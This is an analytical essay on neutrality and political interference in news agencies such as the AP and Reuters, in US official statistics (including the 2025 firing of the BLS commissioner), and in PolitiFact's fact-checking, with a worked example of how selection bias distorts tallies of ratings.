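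Newspapers also kept becoming less partisan long after the telegraph was new. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites an estimate that 95 per cent of American papers claimed loyalty to a party in 1850, while only 9 per cent of dailies called themselves Democratic or Republican by 1980. The study found as much change after the 1910s as before, and the usual explanations accounted for only part of the decline. Baum and Groeling (2013), in *Partisan News Before Fox*, write that most papers were partisan until the 1960s. That is hard to reconcile with 62 per cent independence in 1920, but the researchers probably counted different papers or defined partisanship differently.

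Writing neutrally is different from believing that reporters ought to. The sociologist Michael Schudson dates that belief to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and rejects both the technological and the economic explanations for it. He argues that journalists adopted objectivity partly to bind themselves together, and partly because editors needed a rule for controlling subordinates and training newcomers. He also observes that the norm emerged first and most fully in the United States. European newspapers had the telegraph too, so the telegraph alone cannot explain the norm. Streckfuss writes in *Objectivity In Journalism* that American journalists did not call their work "objective" until the 1920s, when they meant a rigorous method, inspired by science, that would counter the emotional and jingoistic tone of the conservative press.

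Gobright was neutral because his business required it, decades before his profession made neutrality a duty. This kind of neutrality is reliable only to the extent that customers can take their business elsewhere.

### The election of 1876

By 1876 the AP was a partnership between the New York papers and several regional associations. William Henry Smith ran the largest of these, the Western Associated Press. He was an old friend of Rutherford B. Hayes, the Republican governor of Ohio, and had worked to win him the party's presidential nomination.

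The election that November left the Democrat, Samuel Tilden, one electoral vote short of victory, with 20 votes in dispute. Over the following months, Smith advised Hayes and passed him political intelligence while managing a news report that Democratic papers paid for. Democrats began calling the agency the "Hayesociated Press". They also suspected Western Union, the telegraph company that carried the AP's news, of letting Hayes's allies read their private telegrams. A commission created by Congress voted eight to seven to award all 20 disputed votes to Hayes. Hayes later made Smith the collector of customs at Chicago.

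The commission decided the result, and nobody can show that slanted dispatches changed it. But the episode shows that a partisan could run a large part of the AP without losing its Democratic customers. When the New York and Western associations combined their operations in the early 1880s, Smith became general manager of the whole.

Newspapers stayed with the AP because they had no comparable alternative. The AP was allied with Western Union, which gave member papers favourable rates in return for not using rival telegraph companies. Members could also keep local competitors out of the association. A Democratic paper that resigned in protest would have lost most of its national news, while its local Republican competitor kept it.

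Suppose that, after the fee, an unslanted AP report is worth $40 a month to a Democratic paper and the best substitute is worth $35. The paper will leave once readers annoyed by the slant cost it more than $5 a month. If there is no substitute, it will stay until they cost it more than $40. Monopoly therefore greatly increases how much partisanship customers will tolerate, though it does not make an agency partisan. In 1876 the motive came from Smith's loyalty to a friend.

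Rival agencies appeared later, but they were not always truly independent competitors. An inquiry by AP newspapers in 1891 found that senior figures on the AP side, including Smith, held shares in the main competitor. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled that the AP's members had broken antitrust law by restricting their competitors' entry to the association.

### Reuters and its Trust Principles

Reuters tried to secure its independence through its constitution. In 1941 its head, Roderick Jones, resigned after fellow directors learned he had not told them everything about his dealings with the British government. The newspapers that owned the agency then drew up the Reuters Trust Principles. The principles commit Reuters never to pass into the hands of any one "interest, group or faction" and to preserve its "integrity, independence and freedom from bias".

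The trustees enforce the first of these commitments through a special share, created when Reuters floated on the stock market in 1984. It carries enough votes to defeat an unwelcome takeover attempt. The trustees have relaxed the rule once, in 2008, when they accepted a merger with Thomson, a Canadian information company, because they judged that the Thomson family would uphold the principles. The merger gave the family's holding company a majority of the combined business. The trustees have no comparable way to police the news report itself, which depends on the editors.

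Reuters's ownership rules did not stop the British government's secret payments, agreed in 1969 and routed through the BBC, because nobody bought a share in the agency. Clients could not object because the arrangement stayed hidden until the files came to light in 2020. They can threaten to cancel only over slants they can see in the copy or sponsors they know about. Publishing the agency's large sources of income would have helped more than a voting share did.

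### Three disputes over words

An agency that sells to every side needs words that every side will print. Sometimes no such word exists, because the sides are arguing over which word to use.

Reuters bars its journalists from applying the word "terrorist" to specific people, groups or events unless they are quoting or attributing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Stephen Jukes, its global head of news, reminded staff of the policy in a memo, writing that "one man's terrorist is another man's freedom fighter". He also said the policy treated everyone alike and protected reporters in places such as Gaza and Afghanistan. Critics replied that flying airliners full of passengers into office towers is terrorism by any ordinary definition, so avoiding the word withholds a fact. After an outcry, Reuters expressed regret for how the memo had put the policy, but did not change it.

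Some customers changed the wording themselves. In 2004 the Canadian newspaper chain CanWest was inserting "terrorist" into Reuters reports about Palestinian militants. Reuters did not accept the word and asked CanWest to take the agency's name off the altered stories, partly because its reporters might suffer for language they had not written. Gobright had expected editors to add their opinions to his facts in a separate column, not inside his sentences.

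Reuters could claim equal treatment, since its rule covered every armed group. That claim was harder for the AP to make in April 2013, when it told its journalists to stop using "illegal immigrant". They could still call an action illegal, as in "entering the country illegally", but not a person. Kathleen Carroll, the executive editor, explained that the AP was moving away from labels in general. For example, its journalists would write that someone has a diagnosis of schizophrenia instead of calling the person a schizophrenic. The AP also rejected "undocumented", the word many advocates for immigrants preferred, as imprecise.

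Opponents saw the change as a concession to one side, and the timing strengthened their case. Campaigners had been pressing for the change, the AP had defended the old term only months before, and Congress was about to debate an immigration bill. The rule was also hard to apply evenly, because a consistent ban on naming people by their offences would rule out "burglar" and "drunk driver" too. The Los Angeles Times soon made a similar change, while the New York Times still allowed the term but encouraged its reporters to consider alternatives. The term, once treated as ordinary English, became a sign of the user's politics.

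The third dispute began in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The AP kept the old name and told its writers to acknowledge the new one. The AP said the old name was more than 400 years old and had to be recognisable to a global audience, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *AP reporters barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025). Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, answered that it was "a fact" that the water off Louisiana was called the Gulf of America. Her colleague Taylor Budowich accused the AP of ignoring a lawful change of name.

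The AP's treatment of another name in Trump's order supports its claim to have followed a rule. The order also restored the name Mount McKinley to the Alaskan mountain that the government had called Denali since 2015. The AP adopted that name because the mountain lies wholly within the United States and the president has authority over federal place names there. It did not adopt his name for the Gulf, which also borders Mexico and Cuba. The AP applied the same principle to both names, so the different outcomes are consistent with equal treatment.

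The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told the AP that the agency had become a target because many people use its stylebook as a standard. By late 2025 the AP's rule had largely prevailed in newsrooms. *AP, Trump administration argue press-access case before federal appeals court* (Bauder, 2025) cites a Nieman Lab study that found "Gulf of America" mostly in conservative outlets and in trade publications that deal with government regulation.

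### The AP's case against the White House

Leavitt's office began turning AP reporters away on 11 February 2025. Three days later, Budowich announced that the agency would lose its access to the Oval Office and the president's plane indefinitely. Its journalists kept their hard passes, the credentials that admit more than a thousand reporters to the White House grounds, but they lost their place in the press pool, the small group that covers the president where space is limited and shares its reports with other reporters.

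The AP sued three officials on 21 February. Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, refused an emergency order but said that the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). On 8 April he granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that the government need not admit journalists to a room, but once it admits some, it cannot exclude others because of their views.

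On 15 April the White House abolished the pool place it had reserved for the AP, Reuters or Bloomberg, so Reuters and Bloomberg also lost their guaranteed turn because of a quarrel over the AP's stylebook. The AP asked McFadden to enforce his order. He declined, because the new policy was neutral on its face and he accepted the government's assurance that it had not excluded the AP for its viewpoint while the injunction was in force. A rule that applies equally to all agencies can thus have much of the effect of an openly punitive one.

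On 6 June a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to suspend most of the injunction. Courts forbid officials to discriminate by viewpoint in government spaces they have opened to private speech or to the press in general, such as the White House briefing room. In *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), Judge Neomi Rao held that the Oval Office, Air Force One and the president's home at Mar-a-Lago are not such spaces, even when a few reporters are watching. She reasoned that choosing which reporters to admit is like choosing who gets an interview, and a president who talks to a friendly host does not have to talk to a hostile one. She left the injunction in force for the East Room, which is much larger.

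Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, calling the majority's exception to the ban on viewpoint discrimination "novel and unsupported" and pointing out that even the government had not proposed it. The main question is whether the pool is more like an interview or a press conference. The interview comparison fits the size of the room but fits the pool's purpose badly. Pool reporters observe on behalf of journalists who cannot be there, so a president who can pick them by their opinions can shape the account that all the others receive.

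The full court declined to intervene in July 2025. A new panel heard the appeal itself on 24 November, and two of its three members, Rao and Gregory Katsas, had already voted against the AP. Bauder reports that Rao doubted whether any order could work without binding the president personally. The third judge, Robert Wilkins, asked whether officials could also turn away a group of tourists from Kansas because one of them had criticised Trump online. The panel did not rule that day. *A White House press ban was lifted this week* (Boone, 2026) reports that the case was still open ten months later, so the suspension of June 2025 still governed the AP's access.

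A second case has so far gone against the White House. In September 2026 Trump barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the entire White House grounds over coverage he called "fake news". The other four television networks in the video pool refused to film without CNN, and for days the pool supplied no live pictures of the president. In mid-October Judge Timothy Kelly, another Trump appointee, blocked the ban while the lawsuit proceeds. Schroeder (2026), in *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*, traces the protection to Sherrill v. Knight, a 1977 ruling that the White House cannot revoke a press pass without notice, a compelling reason and a chance to respond.

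The government has appealed that decision too. Klasfeld and Kirschner (2026) point out in *New court ruling in the White House press credentials case* that Kelly's order did not explicitly cover Air Force One and similar spaces. For now, then, a president probably cannot take away a reporter's pass for unwelcome wording, but can keep that reporter out of the Oval Office for it.

The AP has lost some of its access because of its rule. Its photographers got into pool events much more often than its writers during 2025. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the policy had hurt the agency's business, since customers expect it to be in the room. The administration replied in its brief that if the AP had built its business on permanent favour, that was "hardly the government's fault". Commercial discipline assumes that customers punish slant, but here a politician imposed a commercial cost for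 a word that most of the customers seem to have preferred.

### Trust in the agencies after the disputes

Polls show little about how these quarrels affected the agencies' standing. In March 2025, a month after the White House began excluding the AP, Pew surveyed Americans about 30 sources, including the agency. Both parties trusted only two of them on balance, and the AP was not one of the two. At least one party must therefore not have trusted it on balance, most likely the Republicans, who trusted far fewer of the sources. Trump's attacks may have lowered Republicans' opinion of the AP, but many of them distrusted most national news organisations long before that, and Pew's similar survey in 2020 did not include the agency.

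Even a clear fall in trust in Reuters would have had several possible causes, because its argument over the word "terrorist" ran for years and overlapped with the Iraq war and with the altered photographs from Lebanon that it had to withdraw in 2006. To link a change in trust to one dispute over a word, a pollster would need to survey supporters of each party shortly before and after the dispute, among people who had heard of the agency.

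The conduct of other news organisations is somewhat better evidence, since they know the AP's work well. Nearly four dozen press organisations and outlets, including Fox News and the New York Times, backed the AP in the appeals court. Supporting its right to be in the room does not mean they considered it even-handed. Fox also had its own interest in the case, because a later president could use the same power against Fox.

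## Protecting official statistics from political interference

Nobody can buy the national unemployment rate from a competitor, whereas a newspaper can sometimes cancel a wire service whose copy it dislikes. The government pays for the figure and may also be embarrassed by it. Rules of procedure are the main barrier to interference, and many of the American rules date from a dispute in 1971.

Unemployment dipped in early 1971. President Nixon's labor secretary, James Hodgson, hailed the drop, but Harold Goldstein, the Bureau of Labor Statistics official who briefed reporters, thought it barely significant. The Labor Department ended the briefings in March. Nixon suspected the Bureau's staff of working against him and had an aide count the Jews among its senior officials. Goldstein lost his role in a reorganisation that autumn.

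The Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2008), which sets statistical policy for federal agencies, traces two reforms to this episode. Congress began monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and OMB issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which governs the release of major economic figures. The directive is meant to prevent early access that could move markets and to keep the publication of figures separate from politicians' interpretation of them.

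The United Nations has a broader code, the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under the principles, agencies should publish impartially, choose methods on strictly professional grounds and explain those methods. They may also comment publicly when someone misuses their figures, which is roughly what Goldstein had been doing. The principles are not binding, and each country decides practical questions such as how long a chief statistician should serve.

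### What each safeguard prevents

A fixed term makes it harder for a new president to install a friendly chief statistician, because the post may not fall vacant for years. The BLS commissioner serves four years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026). The Senate confirmed Erika McEntarfer in January 2024, so she could have expected to serve for the first three years of Donald Trump's second presidency. But the fixed term did not stop Trump from dismissing her.

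Release dates set in advance stop a government from holding back bad news until after an election or rushing out good news before one. If a figure doesn't appear on its date, everyone waiting for it will notice. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36 statistics that agencies must publish on specified dates under Directive No. 3.

Limits on early access to official statistics prevent people from trading on a figure before its release and politicians from getting their own explanation out first. White House economic officials receive the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, before Friday's release, and sign agreements to keep it confidential. They used to have to wait an hour after publication before commenting publicly, so that the agency's own account came first. COPAFS's *Comments on Federal Register Notice* (2019), from a council of professional associations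 concerned with federal statistics, argued that the hour mattered more than ever because officials could now reach the public without going through reporters. OMB revised the timing in its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024), and the wait is now 30 minutes.

In January 2026 Trump himself broke the rule against early disclosure by posting a chart containing the December jobs data at 8:20 on a Thursday evening. CBS News established this in *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data* by matching the chart's totals with the next morning's report. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters. A White House official complained to Fortune (2026) that the media were trying to "foment another fake controversy". Early disclosure can in theory bring fines or jail, but Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said in AM 920 The Answer's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential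 jobs figures* that past offenders had mostly faced little punishment.

If an agency kept its methods secret, a government could have it switch to a more flattering formula. Published methods let outside economists try to reproduce the agency's results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, describes this as an independent check on its estimates. Directive No. 3 also requires agencies to announce changes to their methods. Agencies keep individual survey answers confidential, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and reasoning more easily than the raw data.

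Scheduled revisions stop an agency from correcting only the convenient errors, because it must publish each correction on schedule whether the correction helps or hurts the government.

Outside reviewers can catch weaknesses that staff have missed or come to accept. Until 2025 the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, a group of unpaid experts from universities and industry, advised the BLS and other agencies. A column in the Daily Herald noted that the committee was working on the accuracy of the jobs figures when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disbanded it. Outside review doesn't always protect statisticians, however. The Greek statistician Andreas Georgiou ended up in court even though Eurostat had approved his figures.

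### How the Bureau counts jobs and why it revises the count

Each month the BLS asks about 120,000 businesses and public agencies how many people were on their payrolls in the pay period that included the 12th. It compares employers' answers with what the same employers reported a month earlier, and applies the change to its previous estimate for the whole country:

new total = old total × (jobs now at reporting employers ÷ jobs a month ago at the same employers) + an allowance for businesses that opened or closed.

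The Bureau has only nine to 15 days to collect answers for the first estimate, and some employers miss the deadline. The Bureau keeps accepting answers and publishes revised figures one and two months later (Jacobson, 2025, *Trump's baseless 'manipulated' data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer*).

Late replies can change the headline number a lot because it is a small difference between two very large numbers. Suppose there were 159 million jobs last month, ignoring the allowance for new and closed businesses. Employers with 60 per cent of the jobs in the sample reply on time and report growth of 0.1 per cent, so the first estimate is 159,000 new jobs. The rest reply late and report no growth. This lowers growth across the whole sample to 0.06 per cent, and the Bureau cuts its estimate by about 64,000, to about 95,000, even though no employer's answer has changed.

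On 1 August 2025, the Bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, when forecasters had expected about 100,000. It also cut its estimates of jobs added to 19,000 for May and 14,000 for June, according to The Donut's *America's jobs data has jumped into the spotlight* (2025). These revisions lowered the total for the two months from 291,000 to 33,000. The difference of 258,000 was about one in every 600 American jobs, but it made a labour market that had looked steady look nearly stagnant.

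The revision was large, but 27 of the 482 jobs reports since 1985 had contained bigger ones. Reason (2025) found no sustained pattern of revisions favouring either party. However, the survey did have a real problem with falling response rates, which make its estimates less reliable. By the Daily Herald column's figures, the share of employers responding had fallen from around 60 per cent before the pandemic to 43 per cent.

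Once a year the Bureau also checks its survey against tax records that cover nearly every employer. In August 2024 it estimated from this check that the survey had overstated March 2024 employment by 818,000 jobs. A year later the preliminary correction was 911,000.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

Trump fired McEntarfer within hours of the July report. She was a labour economist who had worked at the Census Bureau, the Treasury and, in a nonpolitical role, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8, and JD Vance, now the vice president, had voted for her.

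The president accused her of both fraud and incompetence. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026), by Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, quotes posts in which he wrote that the day's numbers "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" and that she had faked figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. The posts also cited the overstatement of 818,000 jobs and another of 112,000. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he later gave the Bureau's performance under Joe Biden as his main reason.

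Both overstatements were real, but their timing counts against the charge of fraud. The Bureau disclosed the larger one in August 2024, during the campaign, and the smaller one on 1 November, four days before the vote. An agency trying to elect Harris would have wanted to withhold both. McEntarfer was also poorly placed to rig the figures. The American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. The charge of incompetence is harder to dismiss entirely, because the survey had become less reliable. But response rates had been falling since before she took over, and the administration had just disbanded the group of experts who were trying to help.

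William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, and Groshen, whom Barack Obama had nominated to the same post, responded to the president by signing a letter that called the firing "baseless" and "damaging". This was about as credible a public signal as a statistical agency could hope for, since Beach had nothing obvious to gain by contradicting the president who appointed him.

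It had little visible effect on Republicans. On 9–11 August, YouGov (2025) showed 1,635 adults Trump's claim that the numbers were rigged, then asked them about the dismissal. Among Democrats, 64 per cent thought the firing unjustified and 3 per cent thought it justified. Among Republicans, 9 per cent thought it unjustified and 38 per cent thought it justified. More than half of Republicans were undecided, so they had not simply adopted Trump's view either.

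Trust in the statistics themselves changed less than one might expect. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) reports surveys from before and after the firing, each of more than 1,100 adults. The table shows the share who tended to trust federal statistics, with people who lean towards a party counted as its supporters.

| | June 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
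|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Independents | 46% | 40% | 39% |
| Republicans | 47% | 53% | 46% |
| All adults | 57% | 55% | 52% |

None of these changes between June and September is statistically significant. The result was clearer for a more specific question, whether federal statistics are generally accurate. The share who agreed fell from 40 per cent in June to 32 per cent in September. But it was 36 per cent in late July, days before McEntarfer was fired, and 39 per cent in late August, so the drop came a month or more after she left. In early September the Bureau had announced the correction of 911,000 jobs. That may have done as much harm as the dismissal, because many people would have taken an honest correction as proof of the president's complaint.

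William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the Bureau for the next year. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination when some Republican senators objected. His second choice, the Bureau economist Brett Matsumoto, took office on 11 August 2026. The Senate approved Matsumoto narrowly in a single vote on dozens of nominees, so the margin is little guide to what senators thought of him. Mutikani reports that Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the Bureau would announce it in advance. Groshen welcomed the appointment.

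Matsumoto took over a weakened agency. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The Bureau had already cut the number of prices it sampled for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the household survey during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, so for the first time there was a month with no unemployment rate. Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, argued in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* that whistleblowers would expose any tampering, and that hostile rhetoric and lack of money might do more damage in the long run. She is probably right about the money, since none of the safeguards in Directive No. 3 obliges Congress to pay for enough interviewers.

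### Putting a price on trust in the Bureau

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy using an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after an event and attributes the change to the event. Their measure was the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which counts newspaper articles containing words related to uncertainty about economic policy.

The index averaged 251 in the week before 1 August and 378 in the week that began that day, a rise of 127 points, or about 50%. Only four of the 482 jobs reports since 1985 had coincided with a larger rise. The researchers then tried to remove the effect of other news. Using the past relationship between revisions and the index, they attributed about eight points of the rise to the revisions, which left 118.

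Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, also announced her resignation on the afternoon of the firing. To allow for this and other news, the researchers searched Google News for articles from that week that mentioned uncertainty. Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so they attributed 18.6 per cent of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

To turn points into dollars, they borrowed an earlier estimate that a 90-point rise in the index lasting a month goes with a 1.1 per cent fall in industrial production. They scaled this down to 22 points and a single week, and applied it to an annual GDP of $31,098 billion:

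(22 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) × $31,098 billion ≈ $19 billion.

The Bureau's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 per dollar of budget, which the paper rounds to "about $25".

The result depends heavily on how the researchers divide the week's news. When they instead compared articles naming McEntarfer with articles naming Kugler, the firing accounted for 70 per cent of the rise and the estimated loss grew to $73 billion. Neither method accounts well for tariff news. Trump announced new rates for dozens of countries on the evening of 31 July, and they took effect on 7 August, the last day of the study's window. An article about tariffs that mentioned the weak jobs report in passing would count towards the Bureau's share.

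Other steps in the calculation are doubtful too. Industrial production usually swings more than GDP, most of which is services, so applying its percentage fall to the whole economy probably overstates the loss. But the calculation could understate the loss by assuming that the extra uncertainty lasted one week, since doubts about the Bureau could last for years. The researchers also treat the jump in the index as a loss of public trust, but the index measures what newspapers print. Polls from that month show no clear fall in trust, though investors may have reacted differently from the public.

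The ratio compares the cost of one political act with a year's spending on the whole agency, so it does not mean that another dollar for the Bureau would produce $25. Groshen, one of the paper's four authors, had already publicly condemned the firing. Another, Michael Strain, works at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, so the paper is not the product of one political camp. The safest conclusion is that even a small loss of confidence in widely used figures could cost more than producing them, and the $25 figure is little more than an illustration of this.

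### The Commerce Department drops its ban on political interference

The Commerce Department oversees the Census Bureau and the BEA. Its January 2025 scientific integrity policy barred officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. On 19 August 2026 the department replaced the policy with a version that omitted the ban, and did not announce the change. NPR revealed it 12 days later in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*.

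The economist Justin Wolfers recovered the old policy from an internet archive and compared it with the new one in September in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. "Inappropriate influence" appeared ten times in the old policy and "political interference" four times, but neither phrase appears in the new one. The old policy put a full-time career official with scientific credentials in charge of enforcement and required an annual public report on complaints and investigations.

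The Department of Commerce's new order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), allows any senior employee to do the job. That person reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee. The same official decides whether a complaint deserves an investigation, picks the five people who investigate it and makes the final decision on their findings. Agencies that run their own investigations report on them confidentially twice a year.

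The department did not answer NPR's questions and has given no public reason for dropping the ban, but it has given reasons for having a new policy. The department's order describes scientific integrity as critical to keeping the trust of the American people, and cites Trump's May 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The Department of Commerce presents the executive order as a way to rebuild confidence in federal research through rigorous, transparent and reproducible work. The executive order also told agencies to revisit integrity policies from the Biden years, and the old Commerce policy dated from Biden's last week in office.

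Wolfers defends the new order better than the department did. A government scientist who invents data does serious harm, and the order defines fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, sets deadlines for investigations and allows dismissal as a penalty. He objects that politicians can also corrupt statistics, and that the order deals only with scientists.

He overstates this when he writes that suppressing figures is now "fine". The order covers political appointees who manage scientific work, and its definition of falsification includes omitting results in a way that makes the record misleading. Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general. The federal Trust Regulation, based on a 2018 law, still requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence and gives them control over their methods and release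 dates. But an appointee who withholds an entire awkward report has not clearly committed falsification under the Commerce order, whereas the old policy forbade withholding it. A statistician who objects would now have to complain first to an official who answers to the department's political leaders.

The change came a day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report with claims about voting by non-citizens. NPR traced the report to a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who ran the Bureau under Biden, said the report was an example of inappropriate influence and suspected that the department had rewritten its policy to accommodate it. The timing is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the department had been working on its new science rules since at least August 2025, when it sent the White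 House an implementation plan.

An earlier order, issued in June 2026, had already weakened outside review. In it, the department restricted the methods that the Census Bureau and the BEA may use to stop anyone from identifying individuals in published data. The Census Project objected in *Standard Deviations* (2026) that the order bypassed the public and expert review that usually precedes such a large change of method. The order has also delayed the American Community Survey, a major source of local data, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) by APDU, an association of public data users.

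### Can safeguards work if few people know about them?

Hardly any voters will have read either version of the Commerce policy. In the American Statistical Association's surveys, 42 per cent of adults said they were not familiar with federal statistical agencies at all, and 47 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that federal statistics are generally accurate. People who don't know that a rule exists won't be directly reassured by it or alarmed by its removal.

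Among people who use federal data at least every quarter, 64 per cent consider the statistics generally accurate, compared with 37 per cent of all adults. NORC, which ran the surveys, suggests that openness about methods and safeguards might therefore raise trust more widely. That may be right, but people who already trust the data are also more likely to use it, and frequent users tend to have more education, which is itself associated with higher trust. A more convincing test would be to explain the safeguards to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' trust.

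The safeguards can still support public trust indirectly, because economists, reporters and former commissioners know the rules, notice when somebody breaks them and publicize it. This worked when Trump posted the jobs data early and when Commerce dropped its ban, though in the second case it took 12 days and an attentive reporter. Outsiders can't do this if the rules change in secret, which is one reason the UN principles require governments to publish the rules their statisticians work under. Commerce published its new policy, but ending the annual report on complaints makes later breaches harder to see.

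The weak point is the last step, where experts have to persuade the public. Beach and Groshen were a politically balanced pair, yet few Republicans came to believe that the firing was unjustified. Experts are probably more useful for keeping the confidence of investors and businesses, who can judge their arguments and have money at stake.

An agency can also show its independence by publishing bad news about the people who control it, which the public can understand without an expert's help. The BLS has done so repeatedly. Its first jobs report after the firing showed only 22,000 new jobs in August 2025. On the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. The public has so far given it little credit for this. SSRS found that the share of Democrats with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in federal statistics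 fell from 33 to 21 per cent between June 2025 and March 2026, even though many of the figures published in those months were unwelcome to a Republican president.

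## Choosing and rating political claims: professional fact-checkers

Politicians make far more claims than anyone could check, so fact-checking editors choose a few each day, and much of the dispute over fact-checkers is about those choices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, is supposed to publish an unemployment rate every month, however awkward the number is.

### One claim, from selection to correction

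In 2022 PolitiFact checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 per cent pay raise. The Tampa Bay Times founded PolitiFact in 2007, and the Poynter Institute, a non-profit journalism school, has owned it since 2018. PolitiFact described its procedure in an application to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers. Bigot (2020) assessed the application for the IFCN.

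Reporters look for claims in speeches, transcripts, broadcasts, social media and readers' emails. They ask whether a claim rests on a checkable fact, whether it sounds wrong, whether it matters, whether others will repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would wonder if it was true. The pay raise claim easily passes all five tests. A PolitiFact editor told the American Press Institute that reporters also check some claims just because they find them interesting.

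The reporter then tries to contact whoever made the claim, since PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker. Under the network's code, set out in IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, fact-checkers should do this where possible but can go ahead without a reply. The reporter next looks for evidence in earlier fact-checks, databases, interviews with experts and, above all, original documents. In the case of the pay raise, PolitiFact found that lawmakers' salaries had not changed since 2009, but that a 2022 spending bill had increased their office budgets (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*).

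The reporter proposes one of six ratings.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but omits important details or context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

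Three editors discuss the draft with the reporter. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reasonable reading, what proof the speaker offered and how PolitiFact has rated similar statements. Then they vote, and two votes decide the rating. They rated the pay-raise claim Mostly False because of the office budgets.

If PolitiFact finds an error that changes a rating, it puts a notice at the top of the article and keeps the old version available. For smaller factual errors, it puts the notice at the bottom. In April 2020 it corrected a four-month-old check of Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim about seafood, which had mixed up the live and processed weights of fish and so overstated how much pollock went to China. Sometimes the expert consensus shifts after publication. In May 2021 PolitiFact withdrew a 2020 article on the origin of the coronavirus because scientists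 had begun to dispute the experts it relied on. Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* quotes the withdrawal note.

The network's code has 31 criteria, covering non-partisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. One requires fact-checkers not to "unduly concentrate" on any one side. PolitiFact says it tries to choose claims from both parties "without keeping count", but checks the party in power more often, along with people who repeatedly mislead. Bigot found this acceptable. An earlier assessor, Wagner (2019), examined three randomly chosen months and found no systematic bias in whom PolitiFact checked. He also pointed out that Poynter both runs the network and owns PolitiFact. The assessors are outsiders, but a suspicious Republican would have some reason to discount a certificate from a network run by PolitiFact's owner.

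### What a tally of ratings leaves out

Conservative critics have tallied PolitiFact's ratings, which PolitiFact does not do itself. The Media Research Center, which monitors the press for liberal bias, found that PolitiFact issued 297 ratings of Donald Trump in 2017 and 2018, 209 of them Mostly False or worse, according to NewsBusters' *TILT* (2020), published on the group's own site. Graham (2026), in *PolitiFact TILTS Dramatically Against Trump and Republicans In Its 'Fact Checking'*, counted 37 ratings of Democratic officials over eight months, 14 of them Mostly False or worse, and again concluded that PolitiFact was biased. Trump's opponents can cite the same kind of tally as proof that he lies more, but neither conclusion follows from the counts.

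Two hypothetical parties each make 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. Fact-checkers examine 20 per cent of party A's false claims but 10 per cent of party B's. They also examine 2.5 per cent of each party's true claims, and they get every verdict right.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 200 | 200 |
| True claims made | 800 | 800 |
| False claims checked | 40 | 20 |
| True claims checked | 20 | 20 |
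| Share of checked claims that are false | 67% | 50% |

The parties are equally honest, but A looks much worse. To see why, let *f* be the share of a party's claims that are false, and let *s* and *t* be the chances that checkers take up a false claim and a true one. Among the claims they check, the ratio of false to true is

(*s* ÷ *t*) × (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)).

The first factor is 8 for party A and 4 for party B, and the second is 0.25 for both. Multiplying them gives two false claims for every true one in A's record and one for every true one in B's. A tally shows only this product. If party A had instead made 333 false claims and the checkers had treated it the same way they treated B, its record would still have been 67 per cent false, so the same tally could result from a biased checker or from a less honest party.

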